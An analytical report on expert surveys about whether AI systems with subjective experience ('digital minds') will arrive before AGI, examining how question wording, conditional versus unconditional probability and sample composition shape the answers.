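# Will digital minds or AGI come first? How survey wording shapes experts' answers

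## What do these surveys ask, and what does a reader need to know to interpret them?

A digital mind is a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience, such as being in pain or seeing a colour. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Nobody knows when either will exist or which will come first. The most direct survey of expert opinion on the order is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which asked 67 people in early 2025 how likely it is that the first digital minds will be created before AGI. Few of them thought it likely. Most surveys about the future of AI are about machines' capabilities, and hardly any cover subjective experience.

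### Experience and competence

A creature or system has subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature or system. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) defined it for their respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. They asked only about AI systems. Caviola and Saad's "digital mind" also includes brain simulations, which are programs that reproduce the workings of a brain, but they asked respondents to count only digital minds whose welfare capacity (how much an entity can be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally) is at least roughly that of a typical human.

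The definition of AGI concerns only performance, not feeling, so a system could be an AGI without being a digital mind. For example, software might keep accounts, draft contracts, write code and plan deliveries as well as the people who do these jobs now, yet have no subjective experience. Many AI researchers seem to find this conceivable. Dreksler and colleagues gave respondents a list of human-level capabilities and asked which of them require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no capability on the list that most of the AI researchers thought required it.

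A digital mind could also exist without AGI. If a computer can feel anything at all, which some philosophers deny, a faithful simulation of a small child's brain could be frightened and comforted. It would then be a digital mind, even though it could not do a bookkeeper's job.

Caviola and Saad state that, as they define the terms, neither "AGI" nor "digital mind" implies the other. Their respondents disagreed about whether one could exist without the other in practice. One argument in the written answers was that general intelligence requires emotional intelligence, which requires feeling, so any AGI would also be a digital mind.

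### Why anyone cares about the order

The order matters in practice because it affects how much time there is to prepare. Preparing would mean developing methods for judging whether a system can suffer, rules for how developers may treat one that can, and a plan for a public that may well split over which systems count. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds, and of only one frontier AI company, Anthropic, that had begun to assess the welfare of its models. If digital minds come before AGI, human researchers and existing institutions will have to do this work, and anyone who waits for AGI before starting will start too late. If AGI comes first, waiting seems easier to defend, because attention and money are scarce, some critics think more tangible AI problems should have priority, and AGI systems might help with the science of consciousness. But knowing the order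 would not settle how long the gap is. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected AGI to make digital minds vastly easier to create. If they are right, the gap could be short, and preparation that waited for AGI might still come too late.

### Asking experts when there are no past cases

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases of AGI or digital minds to count. Researchers usually rely instead on expert elicitation, in which they ask informed people to state how strongly they believe something as a number, and then combine the numbers. An answer of 30% is a judgement that the event is about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of which are red.

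Katja Grace leads the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, at the research project AI Impacts. In *FAQ*, she argues that such surveys are worth running because policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. But she sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the survey's 2023 round, adds that AI researchers know the technology but may lack skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

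A further weakness is that nobody can yet check the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main gaps. Without them, no one can tell which forecasters are right 30% of the time when they give an event a 30% chance. The problem may be permanent for digital minds. The AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a median chance of only 60% that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

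It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Very few people specialise in digital minds, so Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups and professional networks. Their sample had 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They warn that it probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Grace's team guards against that kind of bias by writing to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI publication venues and keeping the topic vague in the invitation. This gives a much better sample of AI researchers, but it would not give a sample of people who have thought hard about consciousness, which is a real drawback for a question about digital minds.

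### The surveys

Few surveys cover subjective experience, so much of the evidence on how wording affects answers comes from surveys about AGI and similar milestones. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has run four times, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the rounds. The survey includes two milestones that resemble AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

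The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other large project, a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, describes the aim as mapping the full range of views among experts and the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The eighth wave matters most here, and it appears in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

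| Survey | When | Who answered | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 582 AI researchers; 825 US adults | When an AI system with subjective experience will exist |
| Caviola and Saad | February–March 2025 | 67 experts from several fields | Whether and when digital minds will be created, and whether before AGI |
| AI Impacts, four rounds | 2016; 2022; autumn 2023; December 2024 | 352; 738; 2,778; 1,580 AI researchers | When HLMI and FAOL will be feasible |
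| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when |

When a survey was run matters as much as its sample size. AI Impacts published its fourth round only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Portfolio also reports the survey team's warning that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the team finds names.

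### How to read a forecast

Most of these forecasts are cumulative. "20% by 2030" covers every year up to 2030, so a consistent person's probabilities never fall as the date gets later. Caviola and Saad's median probabilities for the creation of digital minds rise quickly at first and then more slowly, from 4.5% by 2025 to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They do not have to reach 100%, because respondents can believe that digital minds may never be created. The median probability that they will ever be created was 73%.

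News reports usually give only the year in which such a curve crosses 50%. In the 2023 round, the curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so "researchers expect HLMI in 2047" leaves out much of the forecast.

The combined forecast also depends on how the AI Impacts team builds the curve. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points and then takes the mean of all the curves. This method leaves no room for the possibility that the event never happens, because the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%. The combined 50% year also may not match any respondent's own. In an invented example, one respondent gives 90% by 2040 and another gives 10%. Their mean curve crosses 50% in 2040, though the first expects the event well before then and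 the second well after.

When a survey asks for a single probability, its results are usually summarized by the median (the middle answer when all the answers are ranked) and the mean (their sum divided by their number), which can differ a lot. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience in 2024. Their median answer was 1%, and their mean was about 12%. At least half of them answered 1% or less, but a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up. Both figures are correct, but either one alone gives a misleading picture of the group.

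The interquartile range measures how much respondents differ. It is the width of the range that remains after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. When Caviola and Saad asked how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, the median answer was 90% and the interquartile range was 17 percentage points, which is fairly close agreement for a philosophical question.

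This differs from the span between the 25% year and the 75% year on a single forecast curve. That span can be wide even if all respondents give identical answers, because each of them may be very unsure. A confidence interval around an average mainly reflects how many people took part. Grace and colleagues caution that their 2023 interval was narrower than the 2022 interval because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

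### Conditional and unconditional probability

Suppose that you have invited a friend to dinner at eight. There is a 60% chance that she comes at all, and when she does come to dinners she is on time three times out of four. The conditional probability that she is on time, given that she comes, is 75%. The unconditional probability that she is sitting at your table at eight is lower, because it also counts the evenings on which she stays at home:

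P(comes and is on time) = P(comes) × P(on time, given that she comes) = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

Both numbers are correct answers to a question about whether she will be on time, but they differ by 30 points. The surveys contain both conditional and unconditional questions. Caviola and Saad meant their ordering question to be unconditional. For some other questions, they told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, however unlikely they thought that was. Grace and colleagues told respondents to forecast HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and other catastrophes from the forecast.

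The Forecasting Research Institute split its AGI question into two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year in which they expected this, conditional on its happening, and the median was 2050. It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance by 2050. As a rough illustration, half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is nearer to 40%. (Only roughly, because medians from two separate questions do not strictly multiply.)

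### Framing effects and real differences

A framing effect is a difference in answers that comes only from wording or format, when the questions ask about the same thing. This report uses the term more loosely than psychologists do. In psychology, according to a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, it seems to refer specifically to presenting the same information in a positive or negative light.

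The standard way to detect a framing effect is to randomly assign respondents different versions of a question. The groups then differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions. Grace and colleagues did this with two formats. One names a year and asks for a probability, and the other names a probability and asks for a year. Someone with a single settled forecast should give answers that fit the same curve of probability over time in either format, so a systematic gap between the formats counts as a framing effect.

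The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to interpret. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers put the 50% year for FAOL more than sixty years after that for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect only insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, and they say they do not know what accounts for it. Besides the difference in definitions, respondents are asked to assume no major disruption to science only in the HLMI question. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI one, follows a series of questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through examples may itself change people's estimates. Respondents may also have read the FAOL question as asking when employers will adopt the machines, although the text asks about feasibility. If some did, they were answering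 a different question, and part of the gap reflects a real difference between feasibility and adoption.

Respondents can also interpret the same wording differently. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents took "almost all" tasks in the definition of AGI to mean 99% of US jobs, and others may have interpreted it differently without saying so. Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

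Comparing separate surveys gives weaker evidence about wording than randomly assigning different wordings within one survey, partly because opinion changes quickly. The 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though the question stayed the same. Dreksler and colleagues' survey and Caviola and Saad's were less than a year apart, but they differ in who answered, whether brain simulations count and whether a minimum welfare capacity applies, so a reader can't attribute a gap between their numbers to any one of these differences.

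## What did experts answer when asked which comes first?

Of the researchers whose surveys appear in the table above, only Caviola and Saad asked experts whether digital minds or AGI would come first. The median respondent gave a 27.5% chance that digital minds will arrive before AGI. The median falls between two groups who gave very different answers, and the written comments suggest that respondents' answers depended heavily on their beliefs about AGI as well as about consciousness.

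### The questionnaire

Caviola and Saad set out the questions in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (January 2025), shortly before the survey ran in February and March. They told respondents to allow about 30 minutes, or longer for detailed comments, but the median respondent took 68. All the forecasts were optional. Of the 67 respondents, 64 answered the ordering question, but only about 50 answered many of the later ones.

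Before making any forecasts, respondents had to complete a short check by ticking which of four systems counted as digital minds for the survey. The right answers were an American AI system with subjective experience and a roughly human welfare capacity, and a Chinese brain emulation (a detailed brain simulation) that can experience what a biological human experiences. The wrong answers were an AI system that detects colours and shapes but experiences nothing, and an AI system that can do virtually all the economically useful tasks humans can do.

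That last system is more or less an AGI, so respondents had to leave an AGI-like system off the list of digital minds shortly before judging whether digital minds or AGI would come first. This is a fair check of the definition, but it may also have encouraged people to picture the first AGI as a machine that feels nothing. They may then have discounted one reason to expect digital minds first, which is that AGI might require feeling. Everyone saw the same check, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether it had this effect.

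The forecasting questions began with whether digital minds are possible in principle, whether they will ever be created, and whether the first will exist by each of five dates from 2025 to 2100. The next item was about how colleagues would answer for 2040. The ordering question followed, with the same definition of AGI as above in brackets after it: "What's the likelihood that the first digital minds are created before creating AGI".

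By this point respondents had given five dated forecasts for digital minds, but the survey never asked them when AGI would arrive. They had to compare their forecasts for digital minds with an unstated one for AGI. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement about the order comes from disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

One of the general instructions also fits this question badly. Caviola and Saad asked for best guesses and advised anyone weighing up several futures to "focus on your median scenario", meaning the one in the middle of the range. This is sensible advice for estimating a number of years, but it can distort a probability. Suppose a respondent sees a 30% chance that digital minds come first, and AGI comes first in their median scenario. Within that scenario, the chance that digital minds come first is zero, so a respondent who took the instruction literally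 would have written 0% instead of 30%. Probably few people did this, but it could account for some of the very low answers.

### The answers

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% | 86.4% |
| Digital minds will ever be created | 73% | 70.7% |
| The first will exist by 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| by 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| by 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
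| by 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |
| The first will exist before AGI | 27.5% | 30.7% |

Respondents disagreed much more about which comes first than about whether digital minds are possible or will ever be created. The interquartile range was 40 percentage points for the ordering question, compared with 17 for possibility and 20 for creation. The ordering question's standard deviation was 24.2 points.

The answers formed two clusters. The largest group of respondents wrote 0% or close to it, and another group wrote about 50%. The median, 27.5%, lies between the clusters, and few people may have given an answer near it. With 64 answers ranked in order, the median is the midpoint between the 32nd and 33rd, which could have been 25% and 30%. Caviola and Saad interpret the answers around 50% as substantial uncertainty. If they are right, one group was fairly sure that digital minds would not come first,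 another did not know, and almost nobody was confident that digital minds would come first.

They also report that 89% of respondents judged digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI, but they don't say what they counted as unlikely. If "unlikely" means any answer below 50%, only about seven people answered 50% or more, and most of the upper cluster must lie just under 50%. If it also covers answers of exactly 50%, the 89% includes people who had no view either way. The two clusters are a better guide to opinion than this percentage.

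If the 64 respondents had been a random sample of experts, a 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 25% to 37%. They were not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

In *A Future with Digital Minds*, a podcast interview by the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), Caviola said the most common answer was that digital minds were extremely unlikely to come first. He was unsure how to interpret this, because the definition of AGI may not have been precise enough and people may have understood it in different ways.

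### Reasons for expecting digital minds at all

The questionnaire had one text box for comments on all these opening questions. Caviola and Saad grouped the comments by theme, paraphrased them and ordered them roughly by how important and common they judged them to be. The arguments in their report explain how people reached their numbers, but not how many people used each argument, since an argument may come from a single person.

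Many respondents thought digital minds were possible because experience seems to depend on how a brain functions rather than what it is made of. In one argument for this view, a person's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person would go on talking and remembering as before. If only living tissue could support experience, the person's experience would have to fade or disappear at some point while their thinking carried on unchanged. People who find this implausible conclude that experience does not depend on biology.

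Sceptics replied that experience might need a biological basis, or that computational functionalism is probably false. Computational functionalism is the view that being in the right computational states is both necessary and sufficient for experience. Saad is closer to the sceptics than most of his respondents were. In a post about the survey, written with Caviola, he puts the chance that digital minds are possible at around 60%, well below the survey's median.

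Respondents who expected people to create digital minds cited curiosity, demand for companions and uploaded people, and the chance that digital minds will appear as a side effect of building more capable AI. The barrier they mentioned most often was a catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, happening before any digital mind is created. The risk of such a catastrophe accumulates over time, so it lowers the forecasts for 2100 more than those for 2030. This may partly explain why the median rises by 20 points in the 2030s but by only 15 in the second half of the century.

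### Reasons for expecting AGI first

Several arguments for AGI coming first are economic. Companies have stronger incentives to build systems that can do valuable work than systems that can feel. If the work doesn't require feeling, and building systems that feel is difficult and expensive, developers will reach AGI without it. Some respondents added that AGI would then make digital minds much easier to create, and one wrote that experience requires a kind of agency that AI systems will lack until AGI arrives.

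Another argument is that if the AI systems of early 2025 were not conscious, cognitive ability can exist without consciousness, since those systems could already write, program and answer difficult questions. Further gains in ability therefore need not bring consciousness. Caviola and Saad consider this point underappreciated. It is compatible with the argument about replacing neurons, even though that argument treats a separation between thinking and experience as implausible. The artificial parts preserve the whole organisation of a brain, whereas a language model may produce similar answers by very different means.

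Brain emulation could produce digital minds even if machine-learning systems cannot feel, but respondents thought it was a long way off. One comment was that emulations could precede AGI only if developers agreed to stop building AGI through machine learning. Metaculus forecasters seem to share this view. In November 2025, they gave mind uploading a 1% chance of arriving before AGI, according to a related forecast displayed on a question page opened by will_aldred (2024). Mind uploading is narrower than brain simulation, since it means transferring a particular person's mind to a computer, but the figure still suggests that most of the 27.5% comes from machine-learning systems.

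Respondents also noted that the survey counted only digital minds with a roughly human welfare capacity. On some theories of welfare, love and friendship are good for a person in themselves, apart from how they feel. On such a theory, a simple system that can only feel pain might have a much lower welfare capacity than a human, and digital minds that qualify might not exist until after AGI.

### Reasons for expecting digital minds first

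Only a few respondents argued that digital minds would come before AGI. One argument was that AGI requires more than a digital mind does. To do almost every job, an AGI might need a robot body for some of them, while a system can presumably suffer without one. AGI may also need more advanced cognition than a digital mind. Many animals probably feel pain but could not do any office job, which gives this idea some support.

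A related argument starts from the claim, mentioned earlier, that general intelligence requires emotions and therefore experience. If every AGI must be a digital mind, then somewhat less advanced systems with the same emotional capacities would probably be digital minds too, and they would come earlier. This is the most ambitious of the arguments, but people who think a system can have general intelligence without being conscious reject its starting claim.

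Caviola and Saad observe that most of these arguments show that digital minds could come before AGI but give little reason to think that they will. Two arguments about existing systems are possible exceptions. One is that nobody can rule out that digital minds already exist. The other appeals to "model whisperers", people unusually good at communicating with language models and understanding their behaviour, whose work one respondent thought was suggestive of consciousness. A respondent who thinks there is a 4.5% chance that digital minds exist by the end of 2025, and is sure that AGI will not exist by then, should give at least a 4.5% chance that digital minds come first. Only someone who is sure that no current system, and no later one built before AGI, is a digital mind can consistently answer 0%.

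Experts disagreed about the order largely because they disagreed about whether digital minds have to be created deliberately. One respondent expected deliberate creation only after AGI, but thought developers might create digital minds by accident before then while scaling up AI. The survey asked respondents to assume that a machine-learning digital mind is created by 2040, and to estimate what share of the digital minds existing ten years later people will have made intentionally. The median estimate was 37%, but respondents were deeply divided, with an interquartile range of 85 percentage points.

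Another comment was that the same kind of training might produce both AGI and digital minds. In complex environments where rewards are rare and arrive long after the actions that earned them, a system has to plan and keep track of its goals, as animals did during their evolution. If this leads to both general intelligence and experience, the two may arrive close together, and there is little reason to favour either order.

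### Short AGI timelines as an explanation

Caviola and Saad found it noteworthy that respondents considered digital minds unlikely to come first despite giving many plausible arguments that they might. Their explanation is that AGI forecasts rest on measurable performance and visible trends, so people can be fairly confident that AGI will arrive soon, while forecasts of digital minds have no comparable basis. One respondent wrote that "we are also much more lost" about experience than about intelligence. Someone this uncertain will spread the probability over many decades and leave some for "never", so only a small part falls before an early AGI date.

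As a rough illustration, suppose someone shares the median forecasts for digital minds and is certain that AGI will arrive in 2033, Metaculus's median date in June 2025 for the first general AI system. A straight line between the forecasts of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 gives a 26% chance that digital minds exist by 2033, almost the same as the median answer to the ordering question. Suppose a second person shares the same forecasts for digital minds but expects AGI in 2047, the year by which AI researchers' combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance. That person would answer 47%.

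These two people agree completely about digital minds, but one would answer near the median and the other would be in the upper cluster. Respondents' actual reasoning was surely messier, since nobody is certain when AGI will arrive and many respondents thought that either arrival would make the other more likely. Still, the example shows that someone can give a low answer without believing that digital minds depend on AGI. It also fits a comment by Caviola and Saad that Caviola is more open than the median respondent to digital minds coming first, and that this may reflect a different view of when AGI will arrive.

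Short AGI timelines don't explain the answers near 0% as well. The median forecast gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, so even if AGI arrived that year, there would be a substantial chance that digital minds came first. People who answered 0% presumably thought digital minds were much less likely in the near term, thought AGI had to come first for one of the reasons above, or answered for a single scenario.

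### Moving standards for consciousness

One respondent wrote that people expected digital minds to come before AGI until large language models appeared, and now expect the opposite. The respondent thought it unclear whether this change is justified, and compared the situation to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly getting hotter. On this view, evidence for consciousness in AI systems has built up in steps too small to change anyone's mind.

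The claim that expectations reversed is one person's account of recent history. Caviola and Saad point out that nobody has systematically tracked what experts believe about digital minds, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 27.5%. The argument about standards doesn't depend on that history, though. Another version of it is based on how people would have judged today's systems if they had suddenly become available five or ten years ago. Caviola and Saad themselves similarly think that some people, given a description of a current language model ten years ago, would have rated it more likely to be a digital mind than they do now. They suggest this is because odd-sounding answers are more socially acceptable about an imaginary system than about a real product, but they doubt that this justifies the difference.

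They also argue that standards for AGI are harder to shift than standards for digital minds. AGI is defined by what humans can do, and the list of tasks that no AI system has managed keeps getting shorter. Consciousness has many candidate signs and no agreed way of weighing them, so a sceptic can always ask for another sign. This difference could produce the survey's result even if AGI and digital minds were equally close, because people would recognise progress towards AGI and keep dismissing progress towards digital minds.

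The contrast is probably less sharp than they suggest. One of their respondents asked whether AGI already exists, and several found the term ambiguous, so people can move the standard for AGI as well. Learning how AI systems work is also a good reason to give some signs of consciousness less weight. Someone who said in 2015 that fluent talk about feelings would indicate experience was probably not imagining a machine trained on a huge amount of human writing, much of it about feelings. Such a machine would learn to talk this way whether or not it felt anything.

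Both sides of the disagreement over whether ability can exist without consciousness accept that AI systems now do things that people used to associate with conscious minds. If the systems are not conscious, their abilities are evidence that AGI can arrive without digital minds. But if people stopped associating these abilities with consciousness only because they got used to them, the abilities are evidence that digital minds are closer than the survey suggests, and that the answers to the ordering question are too low. The survey can't settle this disagreement because it depends on whether present systems have experiences.

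### Who the respondents were

Experts with different backgrounds gave very different forecasts. Caviola and Saad report each group's median probability that digital minds will exist by 2040:

| Group | Respondents | Median for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 35% |
| People with no specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |
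| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% |

The forecasters' median is far from the researchers' and much lower than the overall median of 40%, but there were only seven forecasters, so two or three different recruits could have changed their median a lot. The mix of groups affects the overall median less than it appears to. For example, the plain average of the four expert groups' medians is about 38%. For the ordering question, the appendix shows the groups as colours in a histogram without giving their medians, so it is hard to tell whether they were as far apart on that question.

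Most respondents belonged to a fairly close intellectual circle. The survey asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how connected they were to at least one community active on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum, three websites where people discuss AI risk and related subjects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The median answer was 7. Fifteen people skipped the question, but at least 27 of the other 52 must have chosen the maximum, which is 40% of the whole sample. Only two respondents reported working in industry. The field is so small that the philosophers David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin both commented on the survey during its development and took part in it.

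Caviola and Saad worry that this made the forecasts for digital minds too high. People who already care about digital minds may join these communities, or members may reinforce each other's views. Caviola and Saad add that studying the subject closely may have given people good reasons to take it more seriously. In the PRISM interview, Caviola offered some evidence against a large bias. His survey of AI researchers with Dreksler and others recruited people through their publications and got similar dates. The AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of AI systems with subjective experience was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

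That comparison is less informative about the order, which depends just as much on when respondents expect AGI. One respondent expected to share other effective altruists' views on AI timelines and to differ greatly from the median person in a wealthy country. If the sample had unusually high forecasts for digital minds, that would raise its answers to the ordering question, but expecting AGI unusually soon would lower them. The two biases could cancel out or either could be larger, so it isn't clear whether a more representative group would give a higher or lower number than 27.5%.

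Caviola and Saad planned to repeat the survey every year, which could at least show whether opinion is changing. Caviola has since launched Cambridge Digital Minds, a research initiative on the social, ethical and governance implications of digital minds, as the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reported in early 2026. No second round of the survey appears to have come out by early October 2026, so there are no newer results or revised wording to compare with the answers from early 2025.

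### The period after AGI

Most respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, some thought AGI would make them much easier to create, and many expected AGI to speed up technology and increase the supply of computing power. From these answers, Caviola and Saad infer that the first digital minds may appear soon after AGI and that their numbers may then grow quickly. They conclude that people who want to improve the lives of digital minds may have reason to favour measures that do most of their good after AGI arrives.

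The argument also uses the claim that digital minds are likely to exist before 2050. "Likely" overstates the result, since the median estimate for 2050 was exactly 50%, which Caviola and Saad themselves call a coin flip. The forecasts of rapid growth are also conditional, because respondents made them for the assumed 2040 scenario.

A large effect on the future also requires that somebody is able to act. If AGI changes the world quickly, there may be many digital minds to help and very little time to agree on how to treat them. One of the respondents' arguments against a moratorium on digital minds also supports an earlier start. If digital minds first appear while computing power is still limited, there will be few of them, so people can learn how to treat them while mistakes do less harm. By that argument, the years before AGI could matter a great deal even if digital minds probably won't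 arrive in them, because a small chance to learn early might prevent much larger mistakes later.

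## Does a 27.5% chance of "before AGI" mean that AGI will probably come first?

A respondent who gives a 27.5% chance that digital minds will arrive before AGI leaves 72.5% for all other outcomes. These include AGI coming first and digital minds following, but also digital minds never being created, and the first AGI itself being the first digital mind. Based on the survey's medians, the chance that AGI comes first and digital minds follow is at most 45.5%.

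### What respondents had to guess

In a footnote to their results, Caviola and Saad explain that they meant the ordering question unconditionally, so a respondent's answer should not exceed their own probability that digital minds will ever exist. The questionnaire did not explain this, and one respondent commented that it was unclear whether to assume that people will create digital minds.

It was reasonable to be unsure about this. The phrase "the first digital minds" suggests that there will be some, just as "my first grandchild" suggests that the speaker expects grandchildren. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Caviola and Saad were explicit. They included the option "digital minds will never be created" when they asked which type of digital mind would come first, and they began many later questions by telling respondents to assume a digital mind by 2040. The ordering question included neither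 that option nor that instruction.

Only one respondent raised the issue, but anyone who adopted one reading without noticing the other would have had no reason to mention it. If all respondents assumed that digital minds will exist, 27.5% would be the probability conditional on their existence, and the unconditional probability would be about 0.275 × 0.73 = 20%.

The footnote doesn't cover the equivalent problem with AGI, which may also never arrive. If digital minds arrive and AGI never does, digital minds still came "before" AGI in ordinary English, just as Mozart died before finishing his Requiem, though he never finished it. But respondents who thought they were meant to assume that AGI will arrive would have left these futures out. The survey had no question on whether AGI will ever arrive, so nobody can correct for this.

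### Four kinds of future

The percentages below illustrate roughly how likely each possibility is. I calculated them from the medians for the ordering question and for creation, and respondents did not give them directly.

| Future | Does it count as "before AGI"? | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds arrive before AGI | Yes | 27.5% |
| The first AGI is the first digital mind | No | 45.5%, shared with "after AGI" |
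| Digital minds arrive after AGI | No | 45.5%, shared with the tie |
| Digital minds never arrive | No | 27% |

No question in the survey separates a tie from "after AGI", though several comments described how a tie could happen. One argued that intelligence beyond a certain level is by default enough for consciousness. If that level is roughly the level of AGI, the first AGI would also be the first digital mind. Another said that developers might reach AGI through whole brain emulation, and a faithful emulation of an adult's brain could presumably both feel things and do a job. Calum Chace, one of the interviewers in the PRISM podcast, suspected that a superintelligence would be conscious by the time anybody built one. Someone with a similar view about AGI could give "before AGI" a 5% chance and still find it very hard to imagine an AGI that feels nothing.

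AGI arrives in some but not all of the futures without digital minds. Where it does, it comes first in a sense, though nothing comes second. If AGI arrived in all of these futures and there were no ties, the chance that AGI comes first would be 72.5%. It would fall below half only if ties and futures with neither technology together made up more than 22.5 percentage points, which is possible but would require putting a lot of weight on ties or catastrophes. So "AGI will probably come first" is a fair reading of the medians if it means only that AGI will exist at a time when digital minds don't, but not if it means that digital minds will then follow.

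People easily confuse the claim that digital minds probably won't come before AGI with the claim that they will probably come after it. Caviola and Saad sorted most of the written arguments under two headings, digital minds after AGI and digital minds before AGI, with no heading for "never". Under "after", they list the comment that digital minds may be difficult to create even deliberately. A nearly identical comment appears among the reasons why nobody will ever create one. In the PRISM interview, Chace suggested that people expect consciousness to arrive slightly after superintelligence. Caviola agreed, adding that participants clearly tended to expect digital minds after AGI. But the survey question was only about "before", so a low answer doesn't establish that participants expected digital minds after AGI.

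### The chance of "before" if digital minds do arrive

To find the conditional probability, divide the chance of "before AGI" by the chance that digital minds ever arrive:

P(before AGI, given that digital minds arrive) = 27.5 / 73 ≈ 38%

This leaves 62% for a tie or a later arrival. Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to spend anything on preparing for digital minds should use unconditional probabilities, because preparation is wasted if they never arrive. Someone who has already decided to prepare, and is choosing between starting now and waiting for AGI, should use the 38% figure, because they can mostly ignore futures without digital minds, where the work does no good whenever it starts.

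The conversion also changes which answer counts as neutral. If a respondent gives digital minds a 73% chance of ever arriving, considers ties negligible and has no idea which will come first, they should split the 73% evenly and answer 36.5%. The median answer of 27.5% is only nine points lower.

Answers around 50% may also express a clear lean towards digital minds, although Caviola and Saad interpreted them as substantial uncertainty. If someone gives digital minds a 73% chance of ever arriving, an unconditional answer of 50% implies a 68% chance that they come first if they arrive at all. These respondents may have been nearly certain that digital minds will arrive, leaned towards digital minds coming first, or answered the conditional question. The last explanation seems likely for at least some of them, because 50% is a natural answer for someone who takes both arrivals for granted and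 can't guess the order.

Dividing by 0.73 hardly changes the answers near zero, since 2% becomes only about 3%. Doubts about whether digital minds will ever exist can't explain most of these answers either. Only eight of 66 respondents gave the creation of digital minds less than a 50% chance. Anyone who gave it at least 50% and answered the ordering question with 2% must have thought that digital minds, if they arrive, have at most a 4% chance of arriving before AGI. Caviola and Saad make a milder version of this point, writing that the 73% may help to explain the 27.5% but that the gap between them suggests other factors also matter. So the conditional answers are probably even more divided than the published ones, with one group still near zero and some of the other group well above 50%.

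### Why 38% is only a rough figure

Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, and even medians within one question may not add up to 100%. When asked which type of digital mind would come first, each respondent divided 100% between a machine-learning system, a brain simulation, some other system and no digital mind ever. The medians were 50%, 15%, 10% and 20%, which add up to 95%.

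The problem is worse for a conditional probability, because it depends on which answers came from the same person. Suppose three people give 40%, 80% and 100% for the chance that digital minds ever arrive, and answer the ordering question with 20%, 30% and 36%. The table shows two ways to pair these invented answers.

| Chance that digital minds ever arrive | "Before AGI", group A | Conditional, group A | "Before AGI", group B | Conditional, group B |
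|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Median: 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |

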